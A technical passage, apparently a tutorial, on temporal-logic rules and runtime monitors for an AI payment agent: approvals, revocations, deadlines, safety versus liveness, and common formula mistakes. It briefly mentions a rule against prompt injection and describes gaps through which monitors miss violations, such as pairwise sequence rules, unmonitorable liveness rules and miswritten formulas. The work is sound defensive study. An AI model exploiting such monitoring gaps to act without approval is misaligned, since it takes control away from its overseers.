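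Declare has a backward-looking version, called alternate precedence. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) gives a formula for it, which becomes G(pay → Y(¬pay S approve)) with the payment agent's events filled in. Each payment must have an approval at an earlier step, with no other payment in between. The two versions agree if each step has at most one event. If an approval and a payment share a step, the first version lets that approval cover that payment, while Declare's version requires an earlier approval. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) derives two ways to break the rule: a payment with no approval before it, and two payments with no approval between them.

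A stricter rule would require the approval in the step immediately before the payment, so that nothing can change between the two. This template is called chain precedence, and *Time to Reason* gives a formula for it that, for payments, becomes G(X pay → approve). The formula is correctly false on "approve, read, pay", but it is true on a run consisting only of a payment at step 0, because X never refers to the first step. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* rules out this case by adding a condition, which here is ¬pay at step 0.

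### Revoking an approval

An approver who notices a mistake may want to withdraw an approval before the agent acts on it. With a proposition "revoke" for the withdrawal, the rule becomes:

(¬pay W approve) ∧ G(revoke → (¬pay W approve))

Each revocation starts a new ban on paying, which lasts until the next approval. The formula is true on "approve, revoke, approve, pay" and false on "approve, revoke, pay". The first part is still necessary, because G(revoke → (¬pay W approve)) alone is true on "request, pay", which contains no revocation.

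Written with the past operator S ("since"), the same rule is G(pay → (¬revoke S approve)). Whenever the agent pays, an approval must have happened with no revocation since. The formula G(revoke → G(pay → O approve)) mixes the two styles and does not work. It is true on "approve, revoke, pay", because O ("once") reaches past the revocation to the old approval. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen discuss this problem with an alarm that must not ring without an earlier fault. After a reset, a fault from before the reset should no longer justify the alarm, but the obvious formula still accepts it. They add an operator, N ("from now on"), which makes the formula after it treat the present step as the start of the run. Putting N in front of the inner G also fixes the payment formula.

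If a payment also uses up its approval, the forward-looking rule needs an initial ban, a new ban after each payment and a new ban after each revocation. With one event per step, the backward-looking rule is still a single condition, G(pay → Y((¬pay ∧ ¬revoke) S approve)). The left side of S can also exclude other events that cancel an approval, such as a change to the invoice.

Alternatively, the program that builds the trace can keep track of approvals. Luvini and colleagues' system carries a clearance forward from step to step until the pilot completes the action or the controller revokes the clearance. With a proposition "approved" that behaves this way, the payment rule is G(pay → approved), which needs neither W nor S. The program must then record revocations correctly.

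The revocation formula also fits rules where something other than a person's decision cancels a permission. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* has a rule against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. After the agent reads untrusted content, it needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. In this report's notation, the rule is G(read → (¬send W confirm)).

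### Bans between two events

Suppose that the finance department freezes payments while it closes its books. Specification Patterns offers two formulas for an event that must not happen between two others. Filled in for this case, they are:

- Between: G((freeze ∧ ¬unfreeze ∧ F unfreeze) → (¬pay U unfreeze))
- After–until: G((freeze ∧ ¬unfreeze) → (¬pay W unfreeze))

The "between" and after–until formulas are both true on "pay, freeze, unfreeze, pay" and false on "freeze, pay, unfreeze". They differ on "freeze, pay", where the department never lifts the freeze. The "between" formula is true on this trace because it forbids payments only during freezes that end. This is usually wrong for an agent. When the agent is about to pay, nobody knows yet whether the freeze will end, and the company wants no payments either way. The after–until formula forbids the payment in both cases.

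Dwyer and colleagues include the opening step of such an interval but exclude the closing one. A payment in the same step as the freeze therefore breaks the rule, but a payment in the same step as the unfreeze does not.

Some bans start after an event and never end. For example, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* has a rule that nobody may modify a file after a check for money laundering, written G(check → G ¬modify). The formula is true on the sequence "modify, check" and false on "check, modify".

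### Two prerequisites

Companies often want two things before a payment, such as an approval and a check of the payee's bank details ("verify"). If the order does not matter, two separate bans are enough:

(¬pay W approve) ∧ (¬pay W verify)

This formula is true on "verify, approve, pay" and on "approve, verify, pay", and false on "approve, pay, verify". The single ban ¬pay W (approve ∧ verify) would require both events in the same step, so it would forbid every payment in a log with one event per step. If either event is enough, ¬pay W (approve ∨ verify) is correct. The Branched Declare extension covers this case by letting a template take a set of events, any of which counts.

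Now suppose that the approver should decide only after the bank details have passed the check. The rule (¬approve W verify) ∧ (¬pay W approve) puts the events in order, but it does so by forbidding early approvals. On "approve, verify, approve, pay" it is false because the approver acted too soon, although the agent then waited for a second approval. A formula that restricts only the agent is:

¬pay W (verify ∧ X(¬pay W approve))

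The formula bans payments until a verification and then, from the next step, until an approval. It is true on "verify, approve, pay" and on the run with the second approval, and false on "approve, verify, pay". If each step has only one event, the backward-looking form is G(pay → O(approve ∧ O verify)), which is easier to extend to a third or fourth prerequisite. Specification Patterns calls this pattern a precedence chain and writes it as F pay → (¬pay U (verify ∧ ¬pay ∧ X(¬pay U approve))).

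A rule that orders events in pairs can accept a run in which the full sequence never occurs in order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* has a "Seq" rule type for calls that must happen in sequence, and it expresses a sequence of three calls as three pairs. If any two calls in the right order satisfy a pair, different pairs can rely on different calls. Suppose the required sequence is "verify, approve, pay". The run "approve, verify, pay, approve" satisfies all three pairs, because verify comes before the second approve, the first approve comes before pay, and verify comes before pay, yet no approval happens between verification and payment.

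A precedence chain can also require one event to come before a sequence of two others, as *Precedence Chain Property Pattern* describes. For example, an agent might be free to read confidential files and free to send email, but need permission before reading a confidential file and then sending an email. The formula, adapted from the catalogue, is F(read ∧ X F send) → (¬read U permit). It is true on "send, read", where no email follows the reading, and on "permit, read, send", but false on "read, send".

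### Why LTL cannot count saved approvals

The rule with one approval per payment is false on "approve, approve, pay, pay", because the ban on paying restarts after the first payment and both approvals came before it. A company might want to let approvals accumulate, so that two approvals allow two later payments. This would require that, at every step, there have been at least as many approvals as payments, which no LTL formula can express.

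The proof uses the fact that every LTL formula has a finite-state automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the formula is true. Suppose a formula for this rule exists and its automaton has N states.

1. The run with N approvals followed by N payments obeys the rule, so the automaton accepts it.
2. While reading the N approvals, the automaton passes through N + 1 states, including the one it starts in. It has only N different states, so it visits one of them twice.
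3. Cut out the approvals that it reads between these two visits. The automaton can follow the same path through the rest of the run. Acceptance depends on which states it visits infinitely often, and the cut does not affect these, so it accepts the shorter run too.
4. The shorter run has N payments and fewer than N approvals. It breaks the rule, so the automaton should have rejected it.

Adding past operators does not make the rule expressible, since each formula that uses them has a future-only equivalent at step 0. If at most three approvals can accumulate, and any further ones have no effect, an automaton only has to store a number from 0 to 3, and the rule can be written in LTL.

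LTL can also limit the total number of payments. "At most two payments" is ¬F(pay ∧ X F(pay ∧ X F pay)), which rules out a third. It is true on "pay, pay" and false on "pay, pay, pay". The catalogue's formula for "at most two" looks similar in purpose but counts differently:

¬pay W (pay W (¬pay W (pay W G ¬pay)))

It counts how many times "pay" changes from false to true, so three payments in consecutive steps count as one. This suits a lasting condition such as "the door is open", but it miscounts a log where each step with "pay" is a new transfer.

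Writing such formulas for larger numbers is tedious. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* adds counters to the logic and writes "at most two transfers" as G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2). The paper tests this rule and three rules mentioned above: the refund after a policy check, the ban on modifying a file and the confirmation after untrusted content. For each rule, the researchers built a run that breaks it using only calls that also occur in permitted runs. Their automaton detected all four violations. A guard that checked one call at a time detected none, which was guaranteed by how they built the runs.

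### The property patterns and how often people use them

Dwyer and colleagues created their catalogue because engineers found such formulas hard to write. One of their examples is the rule that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between somebody's call and the opening of its doors, which takes five nested untils in LTL. The catalogue lets a user look up the type of rule and fill in the events.

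The table shows its five most common patterns with examples for the payment agent. The last column gives the number of specifications of each type in a survey by Dwyer and colleagues.

| Pattern | Example | Formula for the whole run | Number in survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Every request leads to a question to the approver | G(request → F ask) | 245 |
| Universality | Every step is in the audit log | G logged | 119 |
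| Absence | The agent never pays | G ¬pay | 85 |
| Precedence | No payment before an approval | ¬pay W approve | 26 |
| Existence | The agent asks the approver at some point | F ask | 26 |

Precedence and response are easy to confuse. Precedence requires a cause before each effect, while response requires an effect after each cause. A run with an approval but no payment satisfies the precedence formula ¬pay W approve but violates the response formula G(approve → F pay). A run with a payment but no approval violates the precedence formula and satisfies the response formula.

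Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run where the rule applies. There are five scopes. For precedence, Specification Patterns gives these formulas, written here with "open" and "close" as the events that mark the scope:

| Scope | No payment before an approval |
|---|---|
| Whole run | ¬pay W approve |
| Before close | F close → (¬pay U (approve ∨ close)) |
| After open | G ¬open ∨ F(open ∧ (¬pay W approve)) |
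| Between open and close | G((open ∧ ¬close ∧ F close) → (¬pay U (approve ∨ close))) |
| After open until close | G((open ∧ ¬close) → (¬pay W (approve ∨ close))) |

If the events that mark a scope never occur, the rule is true. When "open" happens more than once, the "after" formula can be true even if the agent pays without approval after the first "open". For example, it is true on "open, pay, open" because no payment follows the second "open". If the scope should begin at the first "open", a correct formula is ¬open W (open ∧ (¬pay W approve)).

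Scopes also show how closely the patterns are related. "The approver's consent exists before the first payment" is an existence rule with a "before" scope. The catalogue's formula for it is ¬pay W (approve ∧ ¬pay), which is equivalent to approve R ¬pay by the laws for release.

For the survey, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. The systems ranged from hardware and communication protocols to avionics and databases. They classified each specification by hand, and 511 (92%) matched a pattern. Response, universality and absence together made up about 80% of the sample, and about 80% of the specifications applied to the whole run. Precedence accounted for only 5%, and 25 of its 26 examples applied to the whole run.

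The authors, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications themselves. This probably did not distort the main result, because the three most common patterns ranked in the same order in the other 251. Developing the catalogue did seem to change what its creators wrote, as the share of their own specifications that applied to only part of a run rose from 5% before they developed the patterns to 33% afterwards. The low figure for precedence comes from the hardware and software of the 1990s, so it is weak evidence about AI agents, which obviously need rules about permission.

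About ten of the collected specifications were clearly wrong, because the formula either did not match its description or made no sense. Dwyer and colleagues counted these as matches if the intention was clear and fitted a pattern. They believed patterns would help people write correct formulas faster, but had only anecdotal evidence, mostly from teaching a master's course.

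## Safety, liveness and runs that end

Suppose the payment agent has asked for an approval and is still waiting. If it pays now, it breaks ¬pay U approve, and nothing that happens later can change that. If the approval never comes, the run also breaks the formula, but at no particular step, because an approval could always arrive at the next one. A program that watches the run can therefore report the payment but can never report the endless wait. Weak until avoids this problem by allowing the agent to wait forever.

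### Bad prefixes

The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen. Lamport's example is partial correctness, which means roughly that a program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must eventually happen, such as the program stopping.

The exact definitions use the idea of a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning of a run after which every continuation violates the rule. For ¬pay W approve, "request, pay" is a bad prefix. Geatti and Montanari (2023), in *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences*, define the two classes as follows:

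- A rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix.
- A rule is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so that every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule.

¬pay W approve is a safety property, because a run violates it only if it contains a payment with no approval at that step or earlier. The run up to that payment is a bad prefix. F approve is a liveness property, because any finite run can continue with an approval. G(request → F reply), which requires the agent to eventually reply to every request, is also a liveness property, because any finite run can continue with a reply and no further requests.

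Safety and liveness are technical terms. The rule that a hospital's agent must eventually alert a doctor is a liveness property, even if breaking it would be dangerous.

Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. The formula ¬pay U approve has a bad prefix, "request, pay", so it is not a liveness property. It is not a safety property either, because a run in which neither approval nor payment ever happens violates it without having a bad prefix. Only a rule that every run satisfies, such as pay ∨ ¬pay, is both.

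An until rule does succeed at a definite moment. Every continuation of "request, approve" satisfies ¬pay U approve, so this prefix is a good prefix. A rule is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. A bad prefix of a formula is a good prefix of its negation, so negation turns safety properties into co-safety properties and vice versa. This agrees with the dualities, under which negating a weak until gives a strong release.

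| Formula | Safety | Co-safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬pay U approve | no | yes | no |
| ¬pay W approve | yes | no | no |
| approve R ¬pay | yes | no | no |
| approve M ¬pay | no | yes | no |
| G ¬pay | yes | no | no |
| F approve | no | yes | yes |
| X ask | yes | yes | no |
| G(request → F reply) | no | no | yes |

The first four rows hold for simple operands, such as atomic propositions and their negations. An operand that contains a temporal operator can change the formula's class. For example, (F ask) W approve is not a safety property. A run without any events violates it, but at every step of that run the agent could still ask and then receive an approval, which would make the formula true.

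A practical advantage of safety properties is that a violation can be shown with finite evidence. For example, someone can cut the log off at the unapproved payment and show it to the finance department. Geatti and Montanari note that this also helps in model checking, because a counterexample to a safety property is always a finite trace, which is often more helpful than an infinite one.

### Splitting a rule into safety and liveness

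Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proposed a formal definition of liveness and showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In other words, for any rule P there are a safety property and a liveness property such that a run satisfies P exactly when it satisfies both. One way to construct them is:

- Safety part: the run never reaches a bad prefix of P.
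- Liveness part: the run satisfies P, or it reaches a bad prefix of P.

The safety part is a safety property because a run that has reached a bad prefix of P cannot undo it. The liveness part is a liveness property because every finite run has a continuation that satisfies it. If the finite run is a bad prefix of P, every continuation satisfies the liveness part by its second alternative. Otherwise, some continuation satisfies P and therefore the liveness part. A run that satisfies both parts must satisfy P, since the safety part excludes the second alternative. Conversely, a run that satisfies P never reaches a bad prefix of P, so it satisfies both parts.

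The law p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q splits until into a safety property, p W q, and a liveness property, F q. The payment rule becomes (¬pay W approve) ∧ F approve. The weak until part forbids the agent from paying before an approval, while F approve requires the approver to approve eventually. Strong release splits in the same way, as q M p = (q R p) ∧ F q.

A rule can be split into a safety part and a liveness part in more than one way. For ¬pay U approve, the general construction gives the same safety part, ¬pay W approve, but its liveness part is F(approve ∨ pay) instead of F approve. The two liveness parts differ only on runs where the agent pays and nobody ever approves, and the safety part already rules out those runs.

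The same two researchers later found a way to compute this split. As Manolios and Trefler describe it, the method takes a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads endless runs, and constructs one automaton for the safety part and another for the liveness part. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton, so a program can split any LTL rule this way.

### Recognising safety from the formula

You can often tell from a formula's syntax that it is a safety property. To check, you replace each a → b with ¬a ∨ b and push the negations inward until each stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. If the only temporal operators left are next, weak until, release and always, the formula is a safety property. The rule is usually credited to Sistla, who, as Manolios and Trefler note, characterised safety and liveness for temporal logic formulas. Geatti and Montanari's version allows only next, release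 and always, but it also covers weak until because p W q = q R (p ∨ q).

The rule works because each permitted operator can fail only through finitely many failures of its parts:

- X p fails because p is false at the next step.
- G p fails because p is false at some step.
- q R p fails because p is false at some step and q is false at each of the finitely many steps before it.

"And" fails when one of its parts fails, and "or" fails when both do, so a long enough beginning of the run contains the whole failure. Until and eventually can fail because an event never happens, and no finite beginning of the run can show that.

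The revocation rule, (¬pay W approve) ∧ G(revoke → (¬pay W approve)), passes the test. So does the rule that every payment needs a new approval. The formula G(request → F reply) fails because it contains F.

A formula that fails the test can still be a safety property. One example is the "between" formula for a payment freeze, G((freeze ∧ ¬unfreeze ∧ F unfreeze) → (¬pay U unfreeze)). Its until matters only when an unfreeze is coming, and in that case until and weak until have the same value. Replacing U with W therefore gives an equivalent formula, which passes the test once the negation moves inward and turns the F on the left of the arrow into G ¬unfreeze. The bad prefix can end later than the payment that breaks the rule. "Freeze, pay" is not yet a bad prefix, but "freeze, pay, unfreeze" is.

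According to Geatti and Montanari, who credit the theorem to Chang, Manna and Pnueli (1992), every safety property that LTL can express has a formula that passes the test. It also has one of the form G φ, where φ uses only past operators. The payment rule G(pay → O approve) has this form. A program can therefore check any LTL safety rule by evaluating a single condition at each step, using only the history so far.

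A badly written safety formula can delay the detection of a violation. G(¬pay ∨ (X ask ∧ X ¬ask)) requires that the step after a payment both is and is not a question to the approver. Since this is impossible, the formula is equivalent to G ¬pay, and "request, pay" is a bad prefix. But a program that evaluates the formula piece by piece finds the contradiction only when it reads one more step. Geatti and Montanari describe a classification by Kupferman and Vardi that singles out such formulas, which contain a redundant part that the writer can remove.

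### When the run ends

The definitions so far assume that a run never stops, but an agent's run ends when the agent finishes its task, reaches a limit on its tool calls or crashes. LTLf has the same operators as LTL but interprets them over runs that end. De Giacomo and Vardi studied it in detail in 2013, but the idea is older, and Amjad and colleagues write that people commonly attribute the earliest version to Pnueli.

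In LTLf, "some later step" and "every later step" refer only to steps that exist. With that change, the definitions of always, eventually and the four operators carry over, but next splits into two operators. For a run whose last step is n, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, in effect define them as follows:

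- Strong next: X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- Weak next: X̃ φ is true at step i if i = n or φ is true at step i + 1.

Suppose the payment agent reads a request, asks the approver and then reaches its time limit. The finished run is "request, ask".

| Formula | Value on "request, ask" |
|---|---|
| ¬pay U approve | false |
| ¬pay W approve | true |
| approve R ¬pay | true |
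| approve M ¬pay | false |
| F approve | false |
| G ¬pay | true |

Until is false because the run ends without an approval. Weak until is true because the agent didn't pay at either step.

These values are the same as on an endless run that continues with empty steps, but other formulas can have different values on the two runs. If every step of a finished run is in the audit log, G logged is true in LTLf but false on the endless version, because "logged" is false at the empty steps.

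Strong next and weak next differ only at the last step of a run, where strong next is always false and weak next is always true. The rule that every payment needs a new approval therefore uses weak next on runs that end. If it used strong next, its second part, G(pay → X(¬pay W approve)), would be false on the finished run "approve, pay", because no step follows the payment.

The two versions of next also change the laws. On endless runs, ¬X φ is equivalent to X ¬φ. On runs that end, it is equivalent to X̃ ¬φ instead, since at the last step X φ is false whatever φ is, so its negation is true there. Anyone who pushes negations inward has to switch between the two operators. The expansion laws for until and weak until become:

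- p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))
- p W q = q ∨ (p ∧ X̃(p W q))

On endless runs, until and weak until satisfy the same law, which gives each step still waiting for q the same truth value as the next step. If the wait never ends, the law allows either value. On a run that ends, the last step has no next step. If it is still waiting for q, strong next makes the formula false there and weak next makes it true, and the earlier steps in the wait take the same value. Each law therefore has exactly one solution on a run that ends. Strong release needs strong next in its law, and release needs weak next.

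Some formulas change meaning on runs that end. On endless runs, F G check ("eventually always") means that every step from some point on is a check, while G F check ("always eventually") means that checks keep happening forever. On runs that end, both mean only that the last step is a check. If G F check is true, then F check is true at the last step, where "eventually" can only mean "now". If F G check is true, then G check is true at some step, and it covers every step from there to the last. Conversely, a check at the last step makes both formulas true.

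A company that wants its agent to keep checking for revoked approvals might write G F check. On a finished run, an agent can satisfy that formula by making ten payments and then checking once. G(pay → Y check), which requires a check in the step before every payment, would be closer to what the company wants.

Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, give a similar example about academic reviewing. In their formula, each reviewer reaches a moment after which all the submissions they review will eventually get an evaluation. On a finite run, this means that all these evaluations are present at the last step, which acts as a deadline.

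### Verdicts on a run in progress

The log "request, ask" can come from an agent that has stopped or from one that is still running. Amjad and colleagues call the first kind of log a completed trace and the second a partial trace. LTLf is meant for completed traces. A monitor is a program that reads a run step by step and reports violations. If it applied LTLf after every call, it would report ¬pay U approve as false as soon as the agent read a request, and then as true when the approval came.

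Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed three verdicts for partial traces, based on all the endless runs that could follow:

- True: every continuation satisfies the formula.
- False: every continuation violates the formula.
- Inconclusive: some continuations satisfy the formula and others violate it.

A monitor thus reports "true" at a good prefix and "false" at a bad prefix. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that such a monitor never has to retract either verdict.

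The verdicts after each step of "request, ask, approve, pay, reply" are:

| Latest step | ¬pay U approve | ¬pay W approve | G(request → F reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: request | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 1: ask | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2: approve | true | true | inconclusive |
| 3: pay | true | true | inconclusive |
| 4: reply | true | true | inconclusive |

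On "request, pay, approve", until and weak until both become false at step 1 and stay false. On a run without approvals or payments, both remain inconclusive for as long as the agent waits. The two formulas get the same verdict on every partial trace because they have the same good and bad prefixes. The choice between them affects what a monitor reports only when the run ends or when the monitor has more information about what can follow.

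Such knowledge can come from a model of the system. The three verdicts are normally defined over all continuations, but Bollig also defines monitors that consider only those the system can produce. Suppose the approver's software makes every refusal final. After "request, ask, refuse", no approval can follow, so such a monitor reports ¬pay U approve as false at once. The weak until formula stays inconclusive, because the agent might still pay.

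The verdict on G(request → F reply) stays inconclusive throughout every run. After any finite beginning, the agent could satisfy the formula by replying and receiving no further requests, or violate it by receiving a request and never replying. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same rule as its example of a specification that finite observations cannot decide. In Bollig's terms, a formula is monitorable if every partial trace has some finite continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false, so this formula is not monitorable.

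All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, but a monitorable property can still have violations that no monitor catches. A monitor for F approve can report "true" when an approval comes, but it can never report "false". Bollig also lists a formula of the form F p ∨ G r, which is monitorable although it is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. For the payment agent, an example is F ask ∨ G logged, which requires the agent to ask at some point unless every step is in the audit log. After an unlogged step, the monitor can report "true" if the agent asks, but it can never report "false", because the agent could still ask later.

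Checking several rules separately can also hide a conflict between them. If one department demands F pay and another demands G ¬pay, no run can satisfy both. Each formula alone is inconclusive until the agent pays, but a monitor for F pay ∧ G ¬pay reports "false" before the first step. The verdict on a combined formula therefore does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Bauer and colleagues concluded that a formula's meaning could not be defined from its parts under this scheme. Amjad and colleagues show that it can be if each part contributes the set of all traces that settle it, instead of a single verdict.

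For runs that will end at some point, De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts. They split "inconclusive" according to the value the formula would have if the run stopped now. On the same run as before, the verdicts are:

| Latest step | ¬pay U approve | ¬pay W approve | G(request → F reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: request | false so far | true so far | false so far |
| 1: ask | false so far | true so far | false so far |
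| 2: approve | permanently true | permanently true | false so far |
| 3: pay | permanently true | permanently true | false so far |
| 4: reply | permanently true | permanently true | true so far |

This version distinguishes until from weak until while the agent waits. It is also useful for the reply rule, where "false so far" means that the agent still has a request to answer. When the run ends, a verdict of "false so far" becomes a violation.

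### Deadlines

An agent that puts off its reply for ever never gives a monitor a definite violation of G(request → F reply). A deadline changes this. If the agent must reply within two steps, the rule is:

G(request → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ X X reply))

This formula contains only next and always, so it is a safety property by the syntactic test. On "request, ask, approve", the three-valued verdict is inconclusive after steps 0 and 1 and becomes false at step 2, because the two steps have passed without a reply. This sequence is a bad prefix, so a reply at step 3 would not make the formula true.

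The deadline makes the rule stricter. Every endless run that satisfies the rule with the deadline also satisfies G(request → F reply), but an agent that always replies after three steps satisfies only the rule without it. Whoever writes the rule has to choose the deadline. If it is too short, the monitor reports agents that would have replied in good time, and if it is too long, the report comes too late to be useful. The difficulty of choosing is one reason to leave the deadline out when proving a program correct in advance. The proof then only has to show that a reply comes, without counting steps.

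If the run can end before the deadline, the choice between strong and weak next matters again. Suppose the run stops after "request, ask", one step before the deadline. With strong next, the formula is false, so the agent must reply before the deadline or the end of the run, whichever comes first. With weak next, the formula is true, so the agent need not have replied if the run ends early.

Steps are a poor measure of time for an agent. It might check for the approver's answer fifty times in a minute, or make a single call that takes all day. One solution is to add a time stamp to each event, as in the timed words that Bollig defines, and to use a logic that can express limits such as "within 24 hours". Another is to let an event stand for the deadline. If the agent must answer every request before the office closes, the rule is:

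G(request → (¬close W reply))

This is the same ban with new events: the office may not close between a request and its reply. The agent does not control the closing time, but it can avoid a violation by replying first. "Request, close" is a bad prefix, but "request, reply, close" is not. A clock has to write "close" into the log even when the agent is doing nothing, because otherwise the log of an agent that makes no calls would never show that the deadline had passed.

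The end of the run can also serve as the deadline. In LTLf, G(request → F reply) is false on every finished run in which a request has no reply at the same step or later. The agent therefore has an obligation to reply to each request before its run ends. A check after the end can only report a missing reply, so some systems check for open obligations before they let the agent stop.

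## How plain sentences become wrong formulas

A monitor checks the formula, so if the formula doesn't match the sentence it was meant to express, the monitor enforces the wrong rule without any warning. These mismatches are easy to miss. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The talk's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. The researchers collected wrong formulas from students and experts and catalogued the errors. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later extended the catalogue. The examples are about coloured lights, but the same errors occur in rules about payments.

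### Negation in the wrong place

"Do not pay until a person approves" has its "not" at the front, so it is tempting to write ¬(pay U approve). By duality, this is equivalent to ¬pay R ¬approve, which means that no approval may happen up to and including the first step without a payment. An agent that makes payments forever and never gets an approval satisfies the formula. An agent that gets an approval at step 0 and then pays violates it. The repair is to negate only the payment, as in ¬pay W approve. (With U in place of W, a refusal would count as the agent's failure.)

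In an English sentence with "until", the negation can apply to only the part before "until" or to the whole sentence. The linguistics paper *Punctual Until as a Scalar NPI* (Condoravdi, 2008) gives the example "He wasn't angry until the very end of the ordeal". It can mean that he stayed calm until the end, or that he was angry at first but calmed down before the end. "He didn't become angry until the very end" has only the first meaning, because becoming angry is an event, not a state.

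Paying an invoice is also an event, so the payment rule is clear in English and only the formula is wrong. Rules about states need more care. "Do not leave the session open until the office closes" most likely means that the agent must end the session before then. If "session" is true while the session is open, the right formula is ¬(session U close). The formula ¬session W close would forbid any open session before the office closes.

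### "Always" around the whole ban

A safety rule should hold throughout the run, so a careful writer might add G and get G(¬pay W approve). This starts the ban again at every step, including the steps after the approval. The formula is equivalent to G(pay → approve), which requires an approval at the same step as each payment. The proof has two directions:

- Suppose G(¬pay W approve) is true, and take any step with a payment. ¬pay W approve is true at that step, but "the agent never pays from now on" is false there, so an approval must come with no payment before it. If the approval came at a later step, the present payment would be before it. The approval therefore happens at the present step.
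- Suppose every payment has an approval at the same step, and take any step j. If no approval comes at j or later, no payment does either, so ¬pay W approve is true at j. Otherwise, let m be the first step from j onwards with an approval. The steps from j to m − 1 have no approvals and hence no payments, so ¬pay W approve is again true at j.

In a log with one event per step, an approval and a payment never occur in the same step, so G(¬pay W approve) forbids every payment, even the one in "request, approve, pay". The same argument shows that G(p W q) is equivalent to G(p ∨ q) for any p and q.

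The other operators also give wrong formulas. G(approve R ¬pay) is equivalent to G ¬pay in any log, because release requires ¬pay to hold at the present step. G(¬pay U approve) means that G(pay → approve) holds and that either approvals recur forever or the run ends with an approval at its last step.

Removing the G fixes the formula, because ¬pay W approve is evaluated at step 0 and already covers the whole run. The backward-looking formula G(pay → O approve) does need its G, because the part inside the brackets checks only one step for a payment.

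Some writers put the G inside the until instead, as in (G ¬pay) U approve. This formula is false on "request, approve, pay" because G ¬pay at step 0 covers the whole rest of the run, not only the part before the approval. In the 2024 study, two students translated "green is on for zero or more states, then turns off and remains off" as G(green) U G(¬green). That formula is equivalent to G(¬green), which requires the light to be off from the start. The correct formula is green U G(¬green). Greenman and colleagues point out that such answers would make sense if the left side of the until applied only to the beginning of the run, and they suggest that tools warn about an F or G in that position.

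### A missing "always"

In the 2022 study, the most common error people made when translating English into LTL was leaving out a necessary G. For example, the rule "after a complaint, make no payments until a manager has replied" might be mistranslated as complain → (¬pay W reply). Without a G, this formula applies only to a complaint at step 0, so it is true on "request, complain, pay" even though the payment breaks the rule. The correct formula is G(complain → (¬pay W reply)).

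This G does not cause the collapse described above, because a new ban starts only when somebody complains. The formula needs G around the whole conditional only when an event starts the ban. When the ban starts with the run, ¬pay W approve is enough.

A rule can also need a second G. "Once the payee is on the blocklist, never pay" might become G(block → ¬pay), which forbids a payment only in the same step as the blocking. If the log has one event per step, this formula is true on every run, including "block, pay". The correct formula is G(block → G ¬pay).

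### Reversed operands

Because release has its operands in the opposite order from until and weak until, writers easily swap them. If each step has at most one event, the swapped formulas reduce to statements about step 0:

| Swapped formula | What it means | Value on "request, approve, pay" | Value on "request, pay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬pay R approve | An approval happens at step 0 | false | false |
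| approve W ¬pay | No payment happens at step 0 | true | true |

The swapped release formula is false on nearly every run, so somebody will probably notice the problem on the first day. The swapped weak until formula is more dangerous because it is true on every run that doesn't start with a payment, so a monitor that checks it will almost never report anything. The correct formulas are approve R ¬pay and ¬pay W approve. Testing each formula on one run that obeys the rule and one that breaks it is enough to catch both mistakes.

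### "Exactly once"

"Pay exactly once" can be written as ¬pay U (pay ∧ X G ¬pay), which rules out payments both before and after the one that counts. (On runs that end, X must be weak next.) The formula F(pay ∧ X G ¬pay) is wrong because it only requires that the agent pays at some point and never pays again after that. It is therefore true on "pay, pay", where the second payment satisfies it. Experienced researchers made this mistake in both studies. Greenman and colleagues suggest that new languages might add a version of "eventually" that always refers to the first matching step.

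Four students in the 2022 study split the rule into two parts. For payments, their formula would be (¬pay U pay) ∧ F(pay → X G ¬pay). The study explains that the two parts can refer to different steps. The second part is weaker than this explanation suggests, because the implication is true at any step without a payment. The formula is therefore true on "request, pay, pay", where the request at step 0 already satisfies the second part.

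F in front of an implication is nearly always a mistake. F(request → ask) is true on "request, pay" because the implication holds at the second step, which has no request. If every request must lead to a question, the formula is G(request → F ask).

### What "until" promises

"The agent did not pay until Monday" implies that the agent paid on Monday. Does "do not pay until a person approves" then require the agent to pay after the approval?

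The linguistic evidence explains why some readers might think so. Condoravdi compares two sentences:

- "He wasn't there until six and he may not have shown up at all."
- "He didn't come until six and he may not have shown up at all."

The first is acceptable, but the second sounds contradictory. With an event verb such as "come", "not … until" implies that the event took place, and the speaker cannot then deny it. Condoravdi concludes that English has two words "until", one for how long a state lasts and one for when an event finally happens. Iatridou and Zeijlstra (2021), in *The Complex Beauty of Boundary Adverbials*, argue for a single meaning, and Wright (2024), in *Lexical Ambiguity and Lexicalizations of Punctual Until*, traces the idea of two meanings to a 1974 paper by Karttunen. A policy writer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because readers may draw the inference either way.

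LTL has no such implication, so a company that wants every approval to lead to a payment has to add the response rule G(approve → F pay).

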